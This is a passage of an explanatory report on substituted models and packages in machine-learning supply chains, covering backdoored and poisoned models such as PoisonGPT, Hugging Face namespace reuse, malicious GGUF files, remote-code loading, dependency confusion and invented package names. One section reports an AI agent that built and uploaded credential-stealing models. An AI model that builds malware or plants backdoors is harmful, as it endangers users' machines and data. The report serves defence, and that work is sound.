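# Functional compatibility as a disguise for substituted models and packages in machine-learning supply chains

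## Models, packages and what it means for one to be authentic

A machine-learning supply chain is the series of people, websites and programs through which a trained model travels from its maker to the computer that runs it. Most of its links rely on names. A developer writes the name of a model or code package into a program, and a tool fetches whatever the server holds under that name at that moment. Substitution means delivering a different file, or answers from a different model, under the name the user asked for. It can go unnoticed for a long time because a replacement that loads without error and gives sensible answers looks like the real thing to the user and in the user's tests.

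In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated such a substitution in *PoisonGPT*. They took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, altered it to give a false answer about the first man on the moon, and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one. Suppose a school replaces the original with this copy in its history chatbot. The standard code loads it, its other answers are correct, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differs from the original's by 0.1%. The copy passes all these tests even though it is not EleutherAI's file. ToxiGen would not be expected to detect the change, because it does not test historical facts. Most tests that a buyer would run are similarly limited to the questions someone thought to include.

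### What arrives with an open model

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories then on the site. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that a repository there is a folder that records every change. Its two-part name gives the author and then the model, and the folder contains the weights, the configuration and any code that users need.

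The weights make up most of the download. They are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training, and they come from the laboratory or company that trained the model. The same source normally supplies two smaller parts. The configuration is a short file with the number of layers and the other dimensions that the loading program needs, and the tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works on. Most conversational models also come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads. The original maker usually writes the first version of the template, and people further down the chain edit it freely. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), a study of attacks on such chains, observes that open model hubs treat templates and configuration files as changeable interface code, and that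 publishers who sign their releases often sign the weights but not these files.

Some repositories also include program code for model designs that the standard libraries do not support. The user may then add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base model. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which hobbyists make in large numbers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025, describes thousands of community members producing adapters and other variants after the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in 2022.

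To run a model, the user also installs packages, which are bundles of code such as the PyTorch library or the program llama.cpp. Each package brings in others that it depends on. Companies and volunteers with no connection to the model's maker write most of them. Cloud users often receive all this software as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. An attacker who cannot touch the weights may still reach the machine through this other software. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) lists attacks on PyTorch and a rival library, TensorFlow, some through packages the libraries depended on and others through their automated build systems.

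Each of these is usually called an artifact. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, also applies the term to datasets and algorithms. For someone who installs a model, a narrower definition is enough: an artifact is anything the user receives and then loads or installs.

### The people between the laboratory and the user

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the laboratory's own weights. A large model needs more memory than an ordinary computer has, and quantization shrinks it by storing each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. The resulting file is very different from the original, although the model's outputs change only slightly. Quantized copies for personal computers usually come in GGUF, a file format that packs the weights together with the tokenizer, the chat template and descriptive data, so whoever makes the copy supplies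 all of these.

The publisher of a quantized copy is usually not the model's maker. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and counted 61 publishers. They describe the typical quantizer as a third party who implicitly vouches that the copy is faithful to the original. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models had over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting only recent models and one download per user per day. One of the three, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, against 9.6% for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Hugging Face labels some publishers "Community", which Longpre and colleagues suggest may simply mean teams of volunteers who work together online.

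This makes files harder to check, because it is normal for a copy to come from someone other than the laboratory, and that alone is not a warning sign. A user who picks a volunteer's 4-bit copy, knowing whose it is, has received what they asked for. Substitution occurs when the user receives somebody else's file instead, or when the copy derives from a different model than the one on its label.

### Why a replacement fits

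A substitute can stay in place only if it has functional compatibility, which means that the user's program can load and call it like the original and that it gives acceptable results in ordinary use. Almost any competent language model meets this standard, because the surrounding program passes text in and gets text back.

Engineers had long faced the same problem with ordinary components. In *When Should a Black Box Be Transparent?*, a 2022 instalment of the programmer George Neville-Neil's advice column Kode Vicious, a reader describes a supplier who wanted to replace a critical part with a newer one. The supplier called it a drop-in replacement because the interface was the same, but the reader's tests had found many differences, including in timing. Neville-Neil compares the two parts to bricks of the same colour but different weight and strength, a difference that matters once somebody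 has built a wall from them. He also warns that a vendor may test only the parts that connect to the interface and skip the unusual situations in which a customer's system would have problems.

A functional test checks what an artifact does. The simplest is a smoke test, which checks that the artifact starts and responds. A unit test compares the output for a fixed input with an expected output, and a benchmark scores the answers to a long list of questions. All of these tests sample behaviour, and a backdoor is designed to fall outside the sample by staying hidden on ordinary inputs and appearing under a condition the attacker chose. Tampering also doesn't have to cause a visible fault. The security company Semgrep notes in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that a subtly manipulated model does its damage by influencing decisions, for instance by writing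 insecure code, while everything seems to function.

### Four questions behind one test result

When a team reports that a new model file has passed its tests, this is mainly evidence that the file works. Readers can easily take it to mean also that nobody has changed the file, that it comes from its supposed maker, and that it is safe.

Integrity means that an artifact's bytes have not changed since a specified point. The usual way to check is with a hash, a short value computed from a file's bytes. In practice no two different files share a hash, so comparing a file's hash with an earlier one shows whether the file has changed. Authenticity means that the artifact is the one the named publisher released. A signature is evidence of authenticity because it shows cryptographically that the holder of a certain key or account approved those exact bytes. Not all writers separate the two terms.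 Meiklejohn and colleagues use "model integrity" for both, meaning the assurance that the model on a hub is the one its owner meant to publish and that neither the hub nor anyone else has tampered with it. Safety is a judgement about what the artifact contains and does, which neither a hash nor a signature can establish.

Each of the four answers can be "no" while the other three are "yes":

| Case | Works? | Unchanged since upload? | From the named publisher? | Safe to run? |
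|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher releases a faulty quantized copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A publisher corrects a chat template and keeps the old version name | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company's internal server delivers its own honest conversion under a volunteer's name | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A publisher unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*Broken on Arrival* (2026) covers nonfunctional quantized models in public registries and ways to detect them.

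Quantization can produce the harmless substitute in the third row. Liu and Tsai quantized the same file with default builds of llama.cpp on two kinds of processor and got different bytes in three of the four formats they tried. When they compared the quality of two such outputs in one of these formats, they could not distinguish the difference from zero. A user who received one of these files in place of the other would see the hash comparison fail and would be right to call the file a substitute, but the substitution would have done no harm.

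The authentic but unsafe file is more troubling because it passes every check on its origin. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. The backdoor worked about equally well at every size, so bigger models with more training data were no better protected. The planted behaviour was crude (the model's text degenerated when a trigger phrase appeared), but a laboratory that unknowingly collected such documents would sign and publish the backdoor as part of its own work. An insider could also plant a backdoor deliberately. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process.

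A matching hash can also identify a malicious file. Düzgün's scan had found five malicious models, and Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November 2026. That day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, reported that Ollama, another service that distributes models, still offered a model whose hash was identical to that of one of the malicious files. Because the hashes matched, KIberblick knew the model was an unaltered copy of the malicious file and warned readers against installing it.

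Checking who published a file can also mislead, because an account name can pass to someone else. Saraf and Balassiano found that anyone could register a Hugging Face author name after its owner had deleted it. When they did so and uploaded their own model under the original model's name, user code that requested the original received theirs without any change to the code.

### Motives for substitution

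Criminals use models as bait for malware, and the model only has to seem sound until somebody runs the malicious code. In May 2026 a repository imitated the Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it copied the original's description page almost word for word and included a script that fetched a password-stealing program on Windows machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but adds that HiddenLayer thought the figure was almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. The five models that Düzgün found had 2,428 downloads between them. In two of the five, the malware sat in a part of the file that model-running programs do not read, so the model loaded and worked normally,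 according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). An altered chat template made the model begin its replies with a command, and the malware infected the machine only if the user ran it. The download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims in either case.

An attacker who wants hidden control of a model's outputs needs the model to stay in use, because the model itself does the harm. The false moon landing claim in *PoisonGPT* is an example, though its makers announced it as a demonstration. In July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. This is only limited reassurance, because the same article argues that nobody can yet reliably detect such poisoning.

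Sellers may substitute models simply to save money, since a company that charges for answers from a large model spends less on computing each time it routes a request to a smaller or more heavily quantized one. This is mainly a concern with hosted models, because the customer never receives a file to hash. The replacement contains nothing malicious, but the customer pays for and relies on higher quality than it provides. The swap is likely to lower quality slightly across many tasks, so ordinary testing should catch it more easily than a backdoor that changes nothing until its condition occurs.

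A provider may also replace a model for operational reasons without telling its customers. It may run short of chips and move them to a quantized version, or retire an old release and point its name at the new one. The supplier in Kode Vicious's column also gave a shortage as its reason, but it announced the change, so the customer could test the new part and object. A customer who isn't told keeps relying on evaluations of the old model, including any safety tests from before the launch.

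## What a successful load or import checks

Most people load a model with one line of code that includes the model's name. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, then runs a series of steps, any of which can fail with an error. If none fails, the downloaded files fit together well enough to run. A successful load is weak evidence about who made the files, because nearly everything the library compares comes from the same download.

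### From a name to a set of files

Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses the example of meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf, a language model from Meta. The library looks for the repository with this name and for a revision, which is one recorded version of its contents. Hugging Face's *Models*, the reference page for the loading function, gives the default revision as "main", a branch that moves whenever the publisher uploads a change. The same line of code can therefore fetch different files on different days. The load fails if the repository or revision does not exist, but not if the account behind the name has changed hands. A user who wants one exact version can instead use a revision pin, which is the identifier of a specific commit (a recorded change).

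Large models come in several weight files, called shards, together with an index. The index in Hugging Face's example contains only the total size, 28,966,928,384 bytes, and a list of which file holds each tensor, a named block of numbers such as one layer's weights. Loading fails if a shard is missing. But the index has no hashes, so someone could retrain the model and replace every shard without changing the index, since the names and sizes would be the same.

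The library also reads the configuration and builds a model with the dimensions given there, using random or blank weights at first. It raises an error if the configuration file is missing or describes a type of model that the library does not know. However, the configuration comes from the same repository as the weights. If the repository holds a different model, its configuration describes that model, so the library builds it correctly and the weights fit. The fit shows only that the configuration and weights match each other.

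Some settings do not affect any dimension, such as one that controls how the model encodes the position of each word. Editing that setting changes the model's outputs without causing an error.

### Matching names and shapes

Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* describes how the library then puts the downloaded weights into the model. For each tensor in the file, it finds the model parameter with the matching name, converts the format if necessary and sets the parameter. It automatically translates some older names into their modern equivalents. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, works similarly. A copy of its code in Hugging Face's *model_loading_utils.py* first checks whether the model has a parameter with the tensor's name and then whether the dimensions agree.

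Llama-2-7B has many 4096 by 4096 weight matrices, including one called model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight. If a file contains a matrix with that name and those dimensions, the loader accepts it. The matrix has 16,777,216 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it has 2 to the power of 268,435,456 possible contents, all of which load. They include Meta's weights, a backdoored version of Meta's weights and a matrix of zeros. The numeric type doesn't always have to match either, because the loader can convert 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones.

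PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, has its own loading function, which uses strict loading by default. Strict loading requires the tensor names in the file to match those in the model exactly, according to PyTorch documentation reproduced by the atmospheric-research package Typhon. If the file lacks a tensor or has an extra one, PyTorch stops and lists the "missing" or "unexpected" keys, meaning tensor names. Wrong dimensions cause an error even with strict loading off. In the PyTorch forum question *When load_state_dict, strict=False do not work*, a user got a "size mismatch" after trying to load an image classifier with 1,000 categories into a model with 365.

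Strict loading cannot detect different values because it has nothing to compare them with. Before the load, the model contains only placeholder numbers, which loading is meant to overwrite. One of PyTorch's own tests, in Debian's *test_load_state_dict.py*, replaces a layer's weights in a small network with a 5 by 5 block of ones and some of the network's other values with random numbers. It then loads the result and confirms that PyTorch still reports no missing or unexpected keys. The same test file, in Android's *test load state dict*, adds one extra tensor and confirms that strict loading then fails.

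This is useful because researchers often start a new model from the weights of an old one. A PyTorch tutorial shows how to load one model's parameters into another by renaming the keys until they match.

Transformers is less strict than strict PyTorch loading. By default it stops if a tensor has the wrong dimensions, but it only warns about missing or unused tensors, filling missing ones with newly initialised values and discarding unused ones. It allows this because people often give a general model a new output layer, which the original file lacks. A reply in *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models* explains such a warning to someone who had loaded the language model BERT as a text classifier. But the same warning about a supposedly complete model should stop an installation. The loading function can return the list of missing and unexpected keys, so a program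 can check it automatically. This check will catch damaged files and some careless substitutions, but not a competent one, because a substitute made by altering the original's weights has all the same keys.

Modular's *Weight adaptation*, a guide to loading GPT-2 into the company's MAX software, also requires each tensor to have the exact parameter name and the right shape, but sets no condition on the values.

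### Adapters

An adapter is much smaller than the model it modifies, but it can change just as many weights. A LoRA adapter for the 4096 by 4096 layer leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it, so the layer uses W + (α/r)BA. A is an r by 4096 matrix, B is a 4096 by r matrix, r is the adapter's rank and α is a scaling number. At rank 16, A and B have 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the number in W. Their product is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so the correction can alter every weight in the layer, although its rank can't exceed 16.

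PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, reads the adapter's configuration, inserts empty adapter modules into the layers listed there and then copies in the two matrices. Again, only the names and dimensions have to match. The scaling number α is in the configuration, so someone can strengthen or weaken an adapter without changing its weight file. An adapter can also attach to the wrong base model. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B use the same name and size for the matrix in the example above, so an adapter that modifies only those matrices will load into either model, though it would probably work badly in the one it was not trained for.

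Incomplete adapters are easy to overlook. Hugging Face's *Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter* made Transformers warn about missing adapter tensors; previously it had warned only about unexpected ones. By default, PEFT initializes LoRA's B matrix to zeros, so an adapter layer whose weights fail to load has no effect. If a company relies on an adapter to make a model refuse certain requests, but the adapter's tensors have the wrong names, the model loads with a warning and answers fluently, without the refusals the adapter was meant to add.

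### The tokenizer and the chat template

Programs usually load the tokenizer with a separate line of code. The Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet*, from a programming blog, advises readers always to load it under the same name as the model. The tokenizer's line has its own revision setting, which also defaults to "main", so a user who pins only the model's revision can still receive a changed tokenizer.

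Missing or malformed tokenizer files cause an error, but files with altered contents often load normally. For example, if someone swaps the token IDs of two words, the tokenizer still loads, but the model reads each word as the other. The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer, and it can also be altered without causing a loading error.

### What safetensors prevents

PyTorch traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general-purpose format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program reads it, so a file that looks like a list of numbers can give an attacker control of the computer. Safetensors removes this risk because its files contain nothing to execute. Each file has a header that gives every tensor's name, numeric type, dimensions and position, followed by the raw numbers.

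The format also leaves less room for hidden data. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 (2026) reports for a Hong Kong news site that it does not permit extra data after the weights, where two of the malicious models from Düzgün's scan held their malware. An attacker can still alter the separate configuration files.

A successful load doesn't establish where the weights came from or how the model behaves. A safetensors file's header can include free text about the model, but whoever saves the file writes that text. *PoisonGPT* would give the same false answer about the moon landing if its makers had saved it as safetensors.

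Not every load uses safetensors. Transformers prioritizes safetensors files if the repository has them. By default, vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, allows older PyTorch files as a fallback. Those files are less dangerous in PyTorch 2.6 and later, where the default setting blocks arbitrary code in a pickle from running.

### What a Python import checks

Software packages raise the same problem in a simpler form. When a program imports a module, Python searches a list of folders for a module with that name and runs the first one it finds. Python reports an error if it finds no such module, if the module's code is malformed or if the module lacks a function that the program imports by name, but the module can otherwise do anything.

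All the evidence a user might look at comes from the package itself. The usual version check, which The Coatless Professor gives for Transformers, reads `__version__`, a string inside the package that a modified copy can also contain. The module's name does not show which package the user installed either. The module `cv2` normally comes from opencv-python, but any package can install a module with that name.

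Programmers often add a type check, which tests whether a value is, for example, a number or text, or a schema check, which tests whether a reply has the expected fields. Suppose a spam filter must return a label and a score between 0 and 1. A replacement that returns "not spam" and 0.98 for every message passes both checks. They test whether a component conforms to an interface, which a substitute must do anyway to stay in use.

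### Loading can run the supplier's code

Importing a module runs its code before the program calls any of its functions. Some packages also install startup hooks, which run whenever Python starts, even if nothing imports the package. Loading a model can run code too, though people tend to expect this less of models than of software.

Transformers has built-in code for common model designs. For a new design, the publisher can put Python files in the repository, and the configuration specifies which files the library should use. The user must allow this through the `trust_remote_code` setting. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still advises extra care with such models, and recommends pinning a commit so that the code cannot change after the user has reviewed it. If the configuration points to code in a second repository, that code needs a separate pin.

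*An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes repositories that abused this feature, which the security company JFrog found in November 2026. On 24 November a new account published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files. If a user had allowed custom code, those files ran before the library read any weights and collected passwords and access keys from the machine. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights, so a scanner that examines weight files had nothing to check, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

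Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no victim except the attacker. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the models, and the agent's own test run had leaked its keys. The second model's malicious code would have run whether or not the load succeeded, so an error partway through a load does not mean the machine is safe.

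Leaving the setting off protects users only if the library enforces it. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. A month earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

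Custom code can also affect other models. Isotr0py (2025), in *Avoid overwrite existing local implementation when loading remote custom model*, described a case in which a program loaded a text-search model from the Chinese company Alibaba with custom code allowed, and the model's code replaced the library's built-in code for the Qwen2 family. If the program then loaded an ordinary Qwen2 model, it ran that model's authentic weights through Alibaba's code, even with custom code switched off for the second load. Nobody had intended any harm, and Hugging Face accepted a fix in June 2025.

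### Authenticity has to come first

Teams usually test a model after loading it. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists nine common steps for adopting a model, from choosing a repository to deployment. The compatibility step covers data formats and hardware, and the testing step covers accuracy and performance. None of the steps includes checking who published the file, although the article recommends such checks elsewhere.

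A check after loading comes too late if the files contain malicious code. The code may already have stolen the machine's passwords. It may also have tampered with the check, for example by making the program that computes a file's hash return a false result.

The safer order is to download the files without loading them, check them with tools that were already on the machine, and then load them from the local folder. Loading by name after the check could fetch a newer, unchecked version. The check has to cover the configuration, tokenizer, template and any Python files as well as the weights, because each can change what the model does.

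Loading an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment is a sensible extra precaution. In the JFrog case, the malicious code sent the data it had collected to a repository on Hugging Face, so ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the site but not upload to it. Isolation limits what malicious code can reach, but it doesn't protect against a substitute that runs no malicious code but gives faulty answers.

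## How a trusted name comes to deliver a different file

Because a name in a program is only a pointer, the user's code can stay the same for years while the files it fetches change. Sometimes the publisher changes them, and sometimes a stranger who has acquired the publisher's old name does. Users can also have the wrong name from the start, because they trusted an imitation or a coding assistant made the name up.

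### Branches and tags

Hugging Face repositories use the version-control system Git, and a request can include a branch or tag as well as the repository's name. A branch moves to a new commit with each upload to it. A tag such as "v1.0" looks more permanent because publishers usually attach tags to finished releases, but anyone with write access can delete a tag and create it again on a different commit. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* covers how to manage both branches and tags.

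A label such as "v1.0" can be moved from one commit to another. A user who requests it gets whichever commit has the label on the day of the download, with no warning if the label has moved. Most such moves are harmless corrections. Requesting a specific commit by its identifier avoids them, because Git computes the identifier from the commit's contents.

### Deleted and transferred accounts

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published Saraf and Balassiano's study of reused model names on 3 September 2025. The study describes two ways a name can become available for reuse, using the example of a fictional company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images.

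In the first case, DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account. Requests for its model then return a 404 ("not found") error. Programs that download the model stop working, and somebody will probably notice. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the downloads work again. A user who had seen the error could easily think an outage had ended.

In the second case, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, transfers the models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new location with HTTP code 307. Programs follow the redirect automatically, so the model keeps working and users have no reason to update the name in their code. If an attacker registers the old account name and creates a repository with the model's name, that repository takes priority over the redirect. A transfer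 is more dangerous than a deletion because users start to receive the attacker's model without ever seeing an error.

Hugging Face intends a new repository created under an old name to replace the redirect from that name, since an owner may want to use the name again. In the forum thread *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, started by patrickramos, a user had created a new repository under an old name but was still redirected to the renamed one. The reply attributed this to data stored in the browser and said that Hugging Face had released a change to fix the problem permanently.

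Saraf and Balassiano tested name reuse on two cloud services. One was Google's Vertex AI, whose Model Garden lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face. A green check mark there shows that Google has verified a model's compatibility with the service. The researchers found several models that still had the check mark although their authors no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of those authors' names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, though the container had limited reach within Google's cloud.

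They found the same problem in the catalogue of Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The replacement model there gave them the permissions of the endpoint that ran it, and therefore initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

The researchers had reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks deployment. This removes most of the risk, though a name that is deleted and re-registered by someone else between two scans might still go undetected. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no specific change by either company. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise describes a change only at Google.

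The problem extends beyond the two services. Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, and found thousands of projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a search of the main program would miss them. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also offered several affected models, so its users could receive a substitute without connecting to Hugging Face.

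### What Hugging Face does with released names

Hugging Face had known about the problem since at least 2023. In Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking attack*, researchers renamed a test account and found that its old name could be registered again while requests for it still redirected to the new one. According to The Information, Hugging Face responded that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets when developers renamed them. This leaves less popular models exposed, including ones that a company may depend on heavily even though few other people download them.

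It is unclear whether, or for how long, Hugging Face currently reserves an account's old name after a change. In a detailed July 2026 answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to change your username*, a user who was not on the company's staff reported that the documentation promised redirects for a single renamed or transferred repository, but could find no public statement about reserving old account names. It is therefore safer to assume that a name its owner has given up may be available to strangers.

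Other sites protect some names. When a user renames a GitHub account, the site permanently retires the full names of the account's public container images that have over 5,000 downloads, according to GitHub's *Username reference*. The account names themselves become available 90 days after deletion, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), a study of servers that connect AI assistants to outside tools. The study found that an attacker could claim the old names of 304 renamed GitHub accounts behind such servers. Some package registries put a "security-holding" package under a deleted name so that nobody else can take it, says Garrett Calpouzos of the software company Sonatype in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*. He regards the reuse of model names as an old problem in a new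 place.

Two valid names can also lead to the same address. Hugging Face hosts small web applications called Spaces and forms each one's address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, point out that user/app-name and user-app/name both become user-app-name. A website that embeds one person's application by its address could therefore show another person's.

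### A public package in place of a private one

Software packages have a similar weakness when the same name exists in two places. pip, the standard installer for Python packages, can search a private index together with PyPI, the public one. It treats packages with the same name as versions of one package and normally installs the highest version, so a stranger's public package can displace a company's private one. The security researcher Alex Birsan publicised this weakness in 2021 as dependency confusion (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

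Such a substitution affected PyTorch in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions it publishes every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. Somebody uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, and from 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip received that package instead of PyTorch's. PyTorch warned that the substitute contained added code that collected private data from the machine, including keys used to log in to other computers. The code ran only if a program explicitly imported Triton, and PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

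The victims had correctly requested PyTorch, whose nightly build listed torchtriton as a dependency. PyTorch renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and reserved that name on PyPI with a dummy package.

### Look-alike names

Model names on Hugging Face include the publisher's name, so an imitator can change that and copy the rest exactly. Protect AI, a security company that had scanned more than 500,000 models, reported in *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that accounts were imitating Visa, SpaceX, Ericsson and other well-known organisations. One account was called facebook-llama, a plausible name because Meta, which publishes its Llama models as meta-llama, used to be called Facebook. Its repository included custom code that contacted an outside server when someone loaded the model.

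Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge, but Protect AI notes that website visitors can easily overlook a missing badge and that a program fetching a model by name cannot detect badges. Even an exact name may not belong to the organisation it suggests. In May 2025, developers of the Linux system Debian tried to find out who had claimed "debian" on Hugging Face. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, reported that he could not join that account and concluded that it had no link to the debian.org domain. He set up a temporary organisation called DebianOrg while he pursued the name.

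*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) measured look-alike names across six registries, including Hugging Face, PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry. Its system compares each package's name with those of popular packages for similarity in spelling and meaning. It then filters out harmless matches using other information, such as the description and the list of maintainers, and human analysts review the rest. One name it flagged was TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF. The genuine publisher is TheBloke, whose copy of that model had 92,000 downloads a month.

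The analysts confirmed 301 threats in three months but did not break the total down by registry. Of these packages, 63 contained malware. The analysts classed another 230 as "stealthy", meaning the name seemed designed to mislead but the package was not yet malicious. This label is less certain because it depends on judging intent, although attackers do sometimes wait before adding malware. Of 240 malicious npm packages with misleading names, 32 (13.3%) became malicious five days or more after their release, so a scan on the first day would have found nothing wrong with them.

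Similar names are often innocent. Jiang and colleagues examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged by name alone and judged 464 of them harmless. An installer that blocked every close match would block harmless packages far more often than harmful ones.

### The imitation Privacy Filter and the value of popularity

In April 2026, OpenAI released its Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The genuine repository was openai/privacy-filter, and a malicious imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, appeared in early May. The imitation's model card, Hugging Face's term for a model's description page, was copied from the original and linked to OpenAI's real PDF. HiddenLayer found that its instructions, unlike the original's, told users to download the repository and run a script from it. The script first displayed fake training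 output, so it looked like an ordinary model loader, and then fetched the password-stealing program.

The imitation reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with 667 likes and 244,000 recorded downloads. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts that liked it had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 accounts fitted neither pattern. Some of the accounts that liked the imitation followed another account, anthfu, where HiddenLayer found six repositories with nearly the same malicious script. Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it.

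The account names are strong evidence that most of the likes were fake. The evidence about the downloads is less direct because HiddenLayer gave no similar breakdown. According to heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the attackers probably made some of the downloads themselves to push the repository up the ranking. The number of real victims is unknown. A download counter records requests for files, and one automated program can make thousands of requests without anybody running the files.

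Popularity still has some use. A supposedly famous model with few downloads is suspicious, and years of steady use are harder to fake than one day's surge. But Jiang and colleagues note that programmers often treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, and ConfuGuard uses download counts to decide which names to protect. Attackers can also borrow another project's popularity. *SourceBroken* (2025), a study of a scoring system for PyPI packages, found malicious packages that linked to well-known but unrelated GitHub projects. Three linked to PyPI's own template for new packages, which has more than 5,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

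Even genuine like and download counts are tied to a repository rather than to a particular file. Hugging Face keeps them when the owner renames the repository or transfers it to someone else, so all the likes and downloads shown may be for an earlier file from a previous owner.

### Names invented by coding assistants

Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that does not exist. In a practice called slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name and waits for someone to install it. To measure how often models invent packages, Churilov gave 39,969 Python and JavaScript programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and used a program to extract the package names from their answers. He counted a name as invented if no package by that name existed in PyPI or npm when the model produced it, and checked each registry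 in two ways.

Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, depending on the model. In 2024, a study using the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have since improved far more. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from the name of a real package. An attacker who registered one of the shared names could reach users of several companies' models.

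By November 2026, after about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented had been registered, and at least one of these new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some of the owners may be defenders keeping the names from attackers. His list of shared names became public by accident during that time. He found no sign that this led to more registrations, but his comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

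The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

Language models can also invent a project's owner. People usually remember a project's short name, such as librepods, but not the account that publishes it, so they leave the coding assistant to fill in the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, put such requests directly to six language models, without the checks that a coding assistant might add. For recent trending GitHub projects, the models invented the owner in 92% of cases, though the test used only ten such projects, which the models may barely have seen in training. Hugging Face names also combine an owner and a short name, so a request for a new model by its short name could go wrong in the same way.

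Assistants that look up a name before installing anything can avoid many of these errors, and Churilov's test did not include such assistants. But a lookup shows only that the name exists, so it will succeed once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on the user's own computer. A detection program flagged 179 of the 823 package suggestions as invented, but half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, and the program had flagged them because their metadata looked suspicious. One was skimage, the name that programmers use to import the image library scikit-image. The library is installed under the name scikit-image, so a user who installs skimage because the lookup succeeded gets a different package.

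## Packages that work as expected while doing something else

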